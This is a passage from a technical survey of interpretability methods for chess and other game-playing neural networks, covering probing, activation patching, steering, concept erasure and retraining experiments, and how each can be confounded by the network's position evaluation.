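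Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches the same way in both variants, whereas human opponents also lose their memorised openings in Chess960. If so, the Stockfish games are the better test, and they suggest that some of the network's skill depends on familiar positions. This makes memorisation more plausible in general, but it doesn't show that the network fails to represent knight outposts in Chess960, because it could represent an outpost and still choose a poor move.

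The results by layer are more informative about value confounding than the change of variant. Lomasov and colleagues found that accuracy was highest in layers 2 to 5, often 80–85% with the sparse vector, and fell to 50–65% by layer 15. The two simpler probes read the activations at the point in the sequence from which the network produces its win percentage. The evaluation should be easiest to decode there in the late layers, but the probes did worst in those layers, so the high early scores probably reflect something other than the evaluation. A value-only baseline would test this directly, using only the network's win percentages for the same positions.

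## Intervening on the board and on the activations

Even when adjusted for the evaluation, a probe's score doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to edit either the chess position or the network's activations for the same position, and see how the output changes.

### Editing the position

The simplest experiment is to change one concept on the board, keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs. To test material, a researcher could remove a knight and record how far v falls.

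However, a fall in v is weak evidence of how the network represents material. Losing a knight usually makes defeat more likely, so any network that predicts results well must lower its estimate. Network A and Network B from the earlier example would both do so, although only Network A counts material.

The edit is more informative if the researcher records the probe's output as well as v. Suppose they remove a White rook and move Black's king into the open, so that the network's evaluation stays the same. A probe that reads a piece count should predict 5 points less for White, while one that reads only the evaluation shouldn't change. This is like comparing matched positions, except that the two boards are identical apart from the edit. It has the same weakness, because a probe that combines the evaluation with the exposure of the kings would also pass the test.

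*watch a chess transformer think* describes a similar edit for Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. A knight fork attacks two pieces at once. Removing one of them leaves the same knight move with a single threat, and the score Maia-3 gives the fork is roughly the sum of its scores for the two single threats. This suggests that Maia-3 represents a fork as a combination of simpler threats. However, a general estimate of how much each move gains might add up in the same way, and removing a queen also changes the material balance by 9 points.

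Keeping everything else the same is often impossible. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen in an absolute pin, where moving it would expose its own king to check. Suppose Black has a rook on e8, White has a queen on e4 and a king on e1, and a researcher wants a version of the position in which Black can't capture the queen. Moving the queen off the file puts White's king in check, so "in check" and many other concepts change along with "can capture the queen". If it is Black's turn, the new position is also illegal. Removing the rook avoids the check but takes 5 points of material from Black, and putting a pawn between the rook and the queen adds a pawn. Any of these edits is likely to change the evaluation too.

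Because the concept labels are computed, a program can search for better edits. It could try thousands of small changes to a position, recompute every concept for each one, and keep those that change the target concept while the other concepts and the network's evaluation stay nearly constant. It would probably find some for a plain fact such as the bishop pair, but it might find very few for king safety, because the pawns that shelter a king also count towards material and pawn structure.

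### Small changes that defeat one move

Jenner and colleagues did run a search of this kind, for a different purpose. They wanted to know where Leela stores information about future moves, and they used activation patching, which combines two boards:

1. Run Leela on a puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Run it on an altered version of the puzzle and save the activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered version.
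4. Measure how far the log-odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), have fallen.

If the altered board differs greatly from the original, most squares will have different activations and patching will reveal little about any particular mechanism. The team therefore generated many random changes to a single square or piece, and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a smaller, weaker version of Leela. The weaker network can't solve these puzzles, so a change that matters only to the stronger one probably affects something the weaker one doesn't compute.

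In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target square, averaged only 0.55, enough to take 50% to 37%. The most important square changed with depth, from the altered square in early layers to the third move's target square in the middle layers and the first move's target square near the end.

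Evaluation affects which altered boards this design uses. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek repeated the experiment in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* and kept an altered board only if it lowered the network's win probability minus its loss probability by more than 0.1. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) also requires the altered position to be legal and slightly worse in value. Choosing worse positions makes sense if the aim is to spoil a winning move, but the patched activations then come from a position where the tactic fails and the overall value is also lower.

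Value confounding is still an unlikely explanation for the main result. There is no obvious reason for the network to store a general estimate that the position is worse on the square where a rook will land two moves later. The study also measures the probability of one particular move relative to the others, which needn't fall just because the whole position looks worse. Neither argument applies to a concept like king safety, so a study of it would have to reverse the rule about value and keep only the edits that leave the evaluation unchanged.

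Control edits also matter when measuring effects on move choice. Sandmann and colleagues looked at 2,068 puzzles in which patching had indicated look-ahead and the correct move was Leela's first choice at the second-to-last layer. They then cut a single connection that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. This removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of puzzles. Cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same attention head (a component that passes information between squares) did so in 9.8%, and cutting only the strongest of those did so in 5.8%. Without these controls, the single connection's effect would look larger than it is, because the correct move often has only a narrow lead and almost any disturbance can remove it from first place.

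### Positions that only one idea can win

A third kind of board edit builds a position in which a player has to use a particular concept to win. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) built such positions for an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two edges of the board wins.

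One of their concepts is the bridge, a pair of pieces that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. To test this concept, the team placed a bridge at a random spot and extended it to both edges of the board. They then built the opponent's chain up to the bridge, so that the opponent would win if the agent gave the wrong reply. They added random pieces to make the position valid, and generated 100 such boards for each concept.

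By the end of training, the agent could use all the concepts that help to connect pieces. It did worse on dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. It still wasted a move on a dead cell in 25% of those tests.

Lovering and colleagues describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for having a concept. They note that every connection test could also be described as a test of interrupting a chain that is about to win, and that they didn't check whether the agent misuses a concept on boards where it fails to recognise it. In their results, behaviour started to improve before probe accuracy did. The full agent also passed more tests before its policy network alone did, so an agent using search can pass a test that its network can't yet pass alone.

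The connection tests confound concepts with position value. The right move wins and the wrong one loses, so a network that evaluated positions perfectly but had no other concepts would pass them all. It might also fail the dead-cell tests, because a player who is winning anyway loses nothing by wasting a move. Lovering and colleagues suggest this explanation for the agent's one clear failure, which may therefore show only that the agent is indifferent between moves with the same result.

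Specially designed positions are better at ruling out an interpretation than at confirming one. *fork around and find out part 2* disabled parts of Maia-3 and appeared to trace knight-fork recognition to one attention head in layer 5. *fork around and find out part 3* tested the head on specially designed positions and abandoned that interpretation. The head mostly suppresses pointless knight moves, and it scores knight moves by how much they threaten. This is closer to evaluating moves than to detecting forks, and ordinary positions hadn't revealed the difference because forks are usually strong moves.

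### Editing a direction in the activations

Editing activations instead of the board avoids illegal positions and missing pieces. McGrath and colleagues suggest changing the activations a probe uses to detect "can capture the queen" and seeing what else changes in later layers. They add that this tests whether the network uses those activations, not what would happen if the fact itself changed. They also say the edit may produce activations unlike any the network normally computes.

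A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Obtain a direction for the concept, meaning a list with one number per activation. It can be the probe's weights, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, or a gradient, which gives the change in activations that raises some output fastest.
2. Choose a layer and a strength, using positions that won't appear in the final test.
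3. Edit the activations. Steering adds the direction to them. Patching along a direction instead replaces the part of the activations that lies along it with the amount found in other positions.
4. Record the change in the evaluation and in the chosen move.
5. Repeat the edit with random directions and with placebo directions, which stand for different but related concepts.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, writes the steering step as

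x′ = x + αp

where x is the activations, p is a direction taken from a probe and α is the strength. Karvonen used it on a language model that predicts chess moves as text, to change which pieces the model represents on the board.

The first step can give different directions depending on the method used. In the toy model, the evaluation is V = 0.8M + 0.6K, where M is material and K is king safety. Suppose a layer holds V and K. The probe for material has weights 1.25 on V and −0.75 on K, so adding those weights to the activations raises the evaluation and makes the king less safe. Another method takes the difference in average activations between positions with more and less material. K is independent of M, so its average is the same in both groups, and the difference is a change in V alone. A researcher who used this difference to steer material would be steering the evaluation instead.

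Edits work best when the concept has consequences unrelated to winning. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, edited a network that predicts moves in Othello. Each of their 1,000 test cases specified a target board, such as one with a disc's colour flipped. They compared the network's N most probable moves with the target board's N legal moves and counted the errors. Editing along the probe's direction cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 for flipped discs and from 2.73 to 0.02 for erased discs.

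Value confounding can't easily explain those results. The legal moves follow from where the discs are, so intervening on a direction that only encoded how good the player's position is wouldn't produce the right list of moves. King safety doesn't determine a list like this. Its main consequence is that one side is more likely to win, and intervening on an evaluation direction has the same effect.

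### Pins and a placebo that did more

The clearest example of this problem in chess is in *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. The paper examines absolute pins in the searchless transformer of Ruoss and colleagues.

A linear probe for whether a position contains a pin performed well above three baselines: the raw board, an untrained network and random labels. The study then patched activations along the difference between the average activations for positions with and without a pin, which substantially changed the network's predicted win percentages. Many researchers would have stopped there and concluded that the network uses its representation of pins.

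The first control was a placebo direction for king–slider alignment, a broader concept than a pin. A slider is a bishop, rook or queen, and it is aligned with a king when both stand on the same line. In the Ruy Lopez opening, for example, White's bishop on b5 is aligned with Black's king on e8. The knight on c6 isn't pinned while the pawn on d7 also stands between them, but it is once that pawn moves. At the same magnitude, the alignment direction changed the output more than the pin direction did. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, so the placebo's effect didn't come from including the pin direction.

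The placebo's larger effect means that the size of the effect can't be used as evidence for pins in particular, but it doesn't prove that the network doesn't use pins. Alignment also matters for checks and discovered attacks, so a strong response to it could be useful. It would also be fair to scale each edit to how much real positions vary along its direction, instead of making the edits equal in magnitude. If positions vary three times as much along one direction as along the other, an edit that is ordinary along the first would be extreme along the second.

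The second control measured changes in the recommended move, which were rare. Changes in the predicted win-percentage interval were much more common. These intervals are only about 0.8 points wide, so a small shift can move a prediction into a different one. For example, if the three best moves have win percentages of 62, 58 and 55 and an edit lowers them all by 4 points, every prediction lands in a new interval but the network still plays the same move.

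Editing the network's overall evaluation of the position would have this effect. Editing a real representation of pins might too, since the best move in many positions is the same with or without the pin. A fairer test of move choice would use positions where the best move depends on the pin.

The study also found that probe accuracy and the effect of patching peaked at different layers, both in this network and in a version with 9 million parameters. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where to intervene. A late layer can hold information that no later layer uses, and an edit to an earlier layer passes through more of the network.

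Random directions are a much weaker control than a placebo because they are nearly orthogonal to the evaluation's direction. Leela, for example, has 768 activations per square. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.03 in size, and the largest of 50 random directions reaches only about 0.09. If a supposed direction for king safety has a cosine of 0.2 with the evaluation's direction, then to a first approximation it will change the evaluation about seven times as much as a typical random direction of the same length and twice as much as the most closely aligned of 50, even if the rest of it has no effect.

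### Steering Leela away from safe play

Sandmann and colleagues ran a steering experiment on Leela, with 50 random directions as the baseline, to explain the "forgotten" puzzles, which an intermediate layer solves but the final output gets wrong. In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. They suspected that the last layers favour safe moves too strongly.

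To measure what Leela favours, they calculated how each legal move would change a Stockfish 8 sub-score c, then averaged these changes using Leela's move probabilities π:

preference for c = Σ π(m) Δc(m)

Here Δc(m) is the change in the sub-score c after move m. A positive preference means Leela tends to choose moves that raise the sub-score. The steering direction is the gradient of this preference with respect to the activations at one layer, averaged over all 64 squares in 10,000 positions from computer games. The team added or subtracted this direction at every square, at strengths from 0.25 to 1.5 times the average length of the activations.

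Leela's policy solves 88.6% of the 10,000 puzzles in the general set without steering. The best intervention, steering at layer 13 to put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, raised this to 92.4%. To avoid overstating the gain, the team chose the steering strength on a random half of the puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. At the best strength, steering solved 519 puzzles that Leela had missed but lost 129 that it had solved. It also recovered 71.7% of a separate set of 8,595 forgotten puzzles.

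This is strong evidence about Leela's preferences, but it isn't evidence that Leela stores a concept of threats. The sub-score never has to be present in the activations, because it enters the calculation only as a weight on each move. In a position with two legal moves, where the first has probability p, the gradient of the preference is

(Δc(1) − Δc(2)) × gradient of p

The direction therefore makes one move more likely and the other less likely, and it differs between concepts only in length and sign. Averaging over thousands of positions with many moves gives each concept its own direction, but that direction is still a mixture of changes that favour some moves over others. The same method would give a direction for any function of the board, including one that no network has ever computed. Sandmann and colleagues likewise say that their method measures preferences and complements work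 on representations.

Other concepts also beat the random baseline, but by smaller margins and less consistently across layers. The team thinks this is probably because some sub-scores correlate with move types common in puzzles, such as captures. Concepts that better separated captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the alternatives were also moderately better for steering, with a correlation of 0.37 to 0.45. But three of the four safety-related concepts (the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the vulnerability of the opponent's king) steered better than this relationship predicts. When the procedure could choose among all concepts, it picked a safety-related one in all 200 splits.

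The signs of the weights are evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that steering works by making Leela prefer positions with a higher evaluation. All the sub-scores are oriented so that a higher value is better for the player to move, so if that explanation were right, increasing the weight on each sub-score should help. Instead, Leela solved more puzzles with more weight on its own threats and on the vulnerability of the enemy king, but with less weight on its own king's safety and on reducing the opponent's threats. That pattern fits aggression better than it fits a general preference for good positions.

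A more direct control would replace the sub-score with Leela's own evaluation and steer towards moves that the value head rates highly. The value head already prefers the correct move in almost all forgotten puzzles, so this direction might recover many of them. If it did as well as the threats direction, the gain could simply come from bringing the two heads into agreement.

The solve rate also favours aggression, because puzzles are unusual positions selected for having one forcing move that wins. A network that takes more risks may solve more puzzles while playing worse in ordinary games.

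### Why a change in value is not enough

For small edits, the effect of steering on the evaluation has a simple form. Let g be the gradient of the evaluation at the chosen layer, and let d be a steering direction of length 1. Then

change in evaluation ≈ α × ‖g‖ × cos(angle between d and g)

Any direction is the sum of a part along g and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along g changes the evaluation. The other part is what would make a direction for king safety different from a direction for the evaluation. A researcher who measures only the change in evaluation is therefore measuring how much the concept's direction resembles the evaluation's, which is the suspected confound.

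Increasing the strength doesn't help, and neither does adding positions or random directions. The experiment needs an outcome that depends on the concept other than through the evaluation.

### Comparing directions at the same change in value

One such outcome for material is the willingness to trade pieces. Players who are ahead in material usually want to trade, since the extra material counts for more when fewer pieces remain, while players who are winning for other reasons, such as an attack on the king, often want to keep pieces on the board.

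Suppose a network's preference for trades is 0.5M. A network that represents only the evaluation can't compute this, and its best approximation in the toy model is 0.4V. The table shows how steering would change the preference if the researcher scaled each direction to raise the evaluation by 0.4.

| Steering direction | Layer that holds M and K | Layer that holds only V |
|---|---|---|
| Material | +0.25 | +0.16 |
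| Evaluation | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| King safety | 0 | +0.16 |

All six edits have the same effect on the evaluation, so an experiment has to measure something else, such as trades, to tell the two layers apart. In the layer that holds only V, every direction is really the evaluation direction, so they all have the same effect on trades. In the layer with M and K, the material direction affects trades more than the evaluation direction does, and the king safety direction doesn't affect them.

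In a real network, the test would go as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, choose an outcome that the concept should affect more than the evaluation does.
2. Obtain directions for the concept, for the evaluation and for at least one related concept.
3. For each position, find the strength at which each direction changes the evaluation by the same amount, say 0.1.
4. Compare the outcome across directions, on positions that played no part in finding them.

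The third step works best one position at a time, because an average can hide large changes in balanced positions and tiny ones in decided positions, where the evaluation is already close to its limit. The pin study compared its directions at equal magnitude, and Sandmann and colleagues chose their strengths by solve rate, so neither comparison holds the change in value fixed.

For pins, the researcher could measure the effect of steering on captures on squares that the pinned piece seems to defend. A pinned knight can't recapture, so steering towards "this knight is pinned" should make those captures more attractive than captures elsewhere. Steering towards alignment should affect them less, and steering towards a better evaluation should have no particular effect on them. The network of Ruoss and colleagues suits this test because it gives a separate win percentage for every move, so the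 researcher can subtract the average change across all moves and see which moves gained more than average.

Tactical puzzles allow a similar comparison. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) divides puzzles into forks, pins and skewers (attacks through a valuable piece to one behind it), with separate sets for fitting, validation and evaluation. A researcher could take a direction from each type and test it on all three, keeping the change in position value the same. A direction that led to better moves in general would help with all three types. If each direction helped most with its own type, the result would be much harder to attribute to position value.

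Removing the part of a concept's direction that lies along g and steering with the rest can mix in another concept. In the layer with M and K, this turns the material direction into 0.36M − 0.48K. Steering along it leaves the evaluation unchanged but adds material and makes the king less safe, which is the same mixture as the residual label for material. A change in the outcome could then come from either the added material or the weaker king safety, so the researcher would also have to steer king safety separately.

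A positive result in the matched test would show that the direction does something beyond changing the evaluation. It wouldn't show that the direction matches the human concept exactly, which is why the related concepts matter. If the test finds nothing, the researcher may have picked the wrong layer or a poor outcome to measure, or the network may hold the information in more than one place. In Leela, for example, cutting the look-ahead connection described earlier displaced the correct move in 29.9% of puzzles, but the figure rose to 44.4% when Sandmann and colleagues also cut the corresponding connection in the next layer.

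## Removing a concept from the activations or the training data

If a network needs a concept to play well, removing the concept should make it play worse. Researchers have tested this by erasing a concept from a network's activations and by retraining a network on data that lacks the concept. In chess, both methods have difficulty isolating a concept like material, because material contributes to the evaluation and removing it usually removes part of the evaluation too.

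### Erasing what a probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked which grammatical information the language model BERT uses to predict words. They erased one property at a time with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020):

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Subtract the part of the activations that lies along the probe's weights, so that this probe can no longer distinguish the examples.
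3. Train a new probe on what remains and repeat, because several directions often carry part of the same information. Stop when no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it does its main task.

In this version of the test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and it predicted 94% of words correctly before any erasure. The table compares its accuracy after erasure with its accuracy after the team removed the same number of random directions.

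| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after erasure | Words correct, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

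A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure.

Elazar and colleagues ran a second control, in which they gave the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its final step. If the erasure had removed only that property, accuracy should recover. It recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information too.

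INLP can also leave information behind, because it removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers can sometimes rebuild what it removed. Erasing the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only about 6 to 13 points. A chess network could similarly recompute material from the locations of the pieces, so if erasing material doesn't change its play, that doesn't prove the network can do without it.

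### How a tilted probe damages the evaluation

INLP relies on the probe putting weight only on the concept's features. Kumar and colleagues' lemma, described earlier, shows that a probe may also put weight on the main task's features. In Theorem 3.2, they derive how this affects INLP.

In the earlier example, a layer holds material, measured in pawns, and the evaluation. The best probe for material gave the evaluation half as much weight as material. If the network's output depends only on the evaluation, erasing material should not change the output.

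Imagine every position as a point on a graph, with material on the horizontal axis and the evaluation on the vertical axis. A probe that used only material would point along the horizontal axis. Erasing its direction would move every point sideways onto the vertical axis, and every evaluation would stay the same. The tilted probe points to the right and slightly upwards. Erasing its direction moves the points along that slope, which changes their height:

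new evaluation = 0.8 × evaluation − 0.4 × material

Here is what happens to four positions that the network originally evaluated at +0.5:

| Material | Evaluation before | Evaluation after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pawn behind | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Level | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 1 pawn ahead | +0.5 | 0 |
| 3 pawns ahead | +0.5 | −0.8 |

The erasure would make the network depend on material when it had not before, and extra material would lower its evaluation. The network would play worse, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been using material before the erasure.

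The theorem shows that, under the lemma's assumptions, the first projection always damages the main-task features and later projections can't repair them. If the probe uses only the main-task features, the projection damages them and leaves the concept untouched. Further projections keep shrinking the activations and can eventually reduce them to zero.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on text classifiers whose training gave them no reason to use the concept, so INLP should have left them unchanged. In contradiction detection, INLP reduced the classifiers to random guessing at every level of correlation tested between the concept and the task, except zero. Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, detecting number words, where the concept and task labels agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier depended more on the concept when its accuracy began to fall than it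 had before any erasure.

Chess networks may not meet the lemma's assumptions. Even without those assumptions, a probe for a noisy copy of material tilts towards the evaluation, and the projection then causes the same kind of damage.

### Newer methods of erasure

One problem with INLP is how much it removes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three of the properties. INLP needed 765 projections to erase the 45 parts of speech, although BERT has only 768 activations per word. Word accuracy fell to 14.6%, but removing as many random directions lowered it to 4.9%, so the damage can't be attributed to the loss of part-of-speech information. INLP failed this control for two of the three properties.

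*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed mean projection, which removes the direction between the average activations of examples that have a property and those that don't. It doesn't require training a probe. Erasing the 45 parts of speech this way removed 45 directions and left word accuracy at 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after removing random directions. Another new method, LEACE, left it at 71.0%, compared with 94.0% for random directions. Most of the drop in accuracy under INLP therefore came from removing information other than part of speech.

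*LEACE* (2023) proves that a concept's classes all have the same average activations if and only if no linear classifier can predict the class better than a constant guess. The method makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It can also erase a concept at every layer in turn, which makes it harder for later layers to rebuild the concept.

The same approach works for a numerical concept. For material M, with a variance of 1, the erased activations are

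x′ = x − (Cov(x, M) / r²) × M̂

where M̂ is the best linear prediction of M from the activations and r² is the accuracy of that prediction. After this step, no activation correlates with material.

LEACE doesn't depend on a probe that could be tilted, but it still removes everything that correlates with material, including that part of the evaluation. In the toy model, the evaluation is V = 0.8M + 0.6K, where M is material and K is king safety. The table shows how much of the original evaluation survives when LEACE erases material, and how much returns when the researcher supplies the correct material labels and retrains the output.

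| What the layer holds | r² for V after erasure | r² after returning the labels |
|---|---|---|
| V only | 0 | 0.64 |
| V, and a copy of M that the output ignores | 0.36 | 1 |
| M and K, which the output combines into V | 0.36 | 1 |

The damage is greatest in the first layer, which has no separate representation of material. Its one feature correlates with material, so making that correlation zero removes the feature. The damage does not distinguish the other two layers, although only the last one uses its material feature.

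All three would probably also pass the controls of Elazar and colleagues. Removing one random direction from the thousands in a real layer would hardly affect the evaluation. Returning the material labels would restore most or all of the evaluation, because material helps predict who wins. This second control can detect the loss of information unrelated to material, but it can't show whether the network had used material as a separate quantity.

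In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) try to protect the main task with SPLICE, a method that erases a concept without changing the activations' covariance with a task label. When they erased gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of the language model Llama 2 7B, LEACE weakened the model's use of factual information about gender, while SPLICE strengthened it beyond its original level.

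The toy model shows how such an increase can happen. In a layer with M and K, SPLICE can preserve the covariance with V only by replacing M with a multiple of K. This changes the output from 0.8M + 0.6K to 1.67K. Its covariance with the true evaluation is unchanged, but its r² is still 0.36, and the network now gives king safety far too much weight. In a layer that holds only V, SPLICE has no solution. Holstege and colleagues also prove that retraining a linear output without a weight penalty leads to the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE. They report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

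Other methods go beyond linear erasure. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a neural network probe and avoids the shrinking that Kumar and colleagues describe. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) controls how much it erases through the number of dimensions it keeps. Neither method resolves the conflict between erasing material and preserving the evaluation, because the evaluation contains information about material and a stronger probe can find more of it.

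### Erasing material at equal evaluations

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict doesn't depend on the method. Suppose the task label is which side stands better and the concept label is which side is ahead in material. If the two labels are associated, a representation can't have all three of these properties:

- A linear probe can't read material over all positions.
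- A linear probe can't read material among positions where the same side stands better.
- The average activations still differ according to which side stands better.

An eraser with the first property must therefore lack one of the others. In the toy model, erasing material from the layer with M and K leaves K, which still contains part of the evaluation. At a fixed evaluation, the side with the less safe king must have more material, so material can again be read from K.

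He and colleagues used chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand to demonstrate the problem. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE erased the tube concept, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The team's alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the linear information about the tube that remains within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost with LEACE, with about the same leakage within each diagnosis.

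The chess equivalent would erase only the information in the activations about material among positions with equal evaluations. In the toy model, this means erasing the residual label for material, M − 0.8V. This removes nothing from a layer with only V and one direction from a layer with M and K, which still keeps V, so the evaluation is unchanged in both.

The erasure then can't lower the quality of the evaluation, so the researcher has to measure something else, such as the preference for trading pieces from the previous section. If the network computes that preference as 0.5M, the erasure changes it to 0.4V, and the network starts to favor trades whenever it is winning, even if it has less material. If the layer only ever held V, the preference stays at 0.4V. A change would still not prove that the network counts material, because the residual label also contains king safety with a minus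 sign. Repeating the experiment with the residual label for another advantage, such as mobility, would help show whether the effect is specific to material.

### Text models that had no use for a property

Retraining avoids having to choose an erasure method. The researcher trains a new network on data in which the concept can't help with the task, then probes it for the concept. If the probe can still decode the concept, decodability isn't evidence that the network needed it.

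Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which one concept never varied. For one experiment, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't distinguish the right answer from a wrong one. They compared these models with others trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, and repeated the experiment with singular subjects and with singular objects.

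Probes then had to distinguish past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of model, their accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Results were similar for other models and the two other properties.

Much of the information came from the word embeddings, lists of numbers for each word that another model had learned from a large collection of text. Starting with random embeddings instead lowered the two figures to 63.1% and 63.8%. Both were still above the 50% expected from guessing, so a model can encode a property that its training task doesn't need.

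Ravichander and colleagues showed this more clearly with an artificial task. The model had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and they inserted the letter *c* later in half of the strings at random. A probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained a *c*, even though the *c* was irrelevant to the task. Smaller models encoded less of this irrelevant information.

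Chess networks also receive detailed information that they may not need. NNUE's input contains the location of every piece, and its first hidden layers can preserve much of that information even if a particular arrangement never helped in training. Because chess networks can play each other, researchers can use playing strength to measure how useful a single property is. Language models have no obvious equivalent.

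### Six versions of Stockfish

Pálsson and Björnsson used this advantage in their 2024 study. They trained a regular version of the NNUE network from Stockfish 15.1 and six restricted versions. Each restricted version trained without any position that showed one particular concept:

- **Queen advantage:** only one side has a queen.
- **Rook, bishop and knight pair advantage:** only one side has a pair of the piece (three separate concepts).
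- **Opposite-coloured bishops:** each side has one bishop, and the two are on different colours.
- **Five dark-square pawns:** exactly five pawns stand on dark squares. The team invented this concept as one that should be irrelevant to good play.

The training positions came from Leela Chess Zero. Whenever a sample contained the forbidden concept, the program discarded it and drew another until the batch was full. All versions therefore trained on batches of the same size, each for 500 epochs. Removing any one concept discarded less than 14% of the dataset.

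Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against the regular one, 3,000 at each of three search depths. The team measured each concept's importance by how much Elo the restricted version lost.

| Concept missing from training | Score against the regular version | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
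| Knight pair | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five dark-square pawns | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The loss for the pawn pattern isn't significant, and neither is the difference between the rook pair and the knight pair. The order otherwise agrees well with chess literature, in which the bishop pair is considered much more valuable than a pair of knights.

To check that the restricted versions had changed as intended, Pálsson and Björnsson regressed each network's evaluation on the differences in piece counts. The version without bishop pair positions undervalued the second bishop. The one without knight pair positions overvalued the second knight, and the one without queen advantages valued a queen at about half a pawn less than before. Removing rook pair positions had little effect on the value of a second rook.

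The small change for the queen is surprising, because that network had never trained on a position where only one side had a queen. It may have learned a queen's value from positions where a queen was about to be lost, or where one side had two queens and the other had one. Either way, removing every example of the concept from the training data left most of the network's information about it intact.

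### Probe accuracy and importance

The team probed the second layer of the regular network, the restricted networks and an untrained network, using a million positions from Lichess games. They compared a linear probe, a set of decision trees and a small neural network with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units.

Queen advantage was the easiest concept to decode and the pawn pattern the hardest. The bishop pair and the knight pair were almost equally decodable, even though removing the bishop pair concept lowered Elo more than twice as much. So even in this small set, probe accuracy alone would have been a misleading measure of how much a concept matters.

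Probes on the restricted networks did noticeably worse on queen advantage and the bishop pair. For the less important concepts, accuracy stayed about the same even though the network had never trained on an example of the concept. This matches the result of Ravichander and colleagues. A good probing score for the knight pair on the regular network is therefore no evidence that the network learned the concept from examples.

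The team then asked which probing score best tracks importance. The table gives each score's correlation with Elo loss across the six concepts. The numbers in brackets are the average errors, in Elo, of a linear model that predicts each concept's importance after being fitted to the other five.

| Probe | Accuracy on the regular network | After subtracting the restricted network's accuracy | After subtracting the untrained network's accuracy |
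|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 (9.6) | 0.83 (5.7) | 0.64 (10.5) |
| Decision trees | 0.68 (9.8) | 0.87 (5.8) | 0.67 (10.2) |
| Neural network | 0.73 (8.8) | 0.92 (3.7) | 0.72 (8.9) |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that accuracy alone is an unreliable guide to importance. They found that subtracting the restricted network's accuracy works much better, but that the untrained baseline didn't help. In the doctoral thesis that includes this study, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) likewise calls the link between probing results and importance only moderate.

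Six concepts are very few for comparing correlations. If we treat them as a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval is −0.20 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.73, and 0.43 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the one in the middle column is significant. We can't conclude anything about untrained baselines in general from the difference between 0.73 and 0.72.

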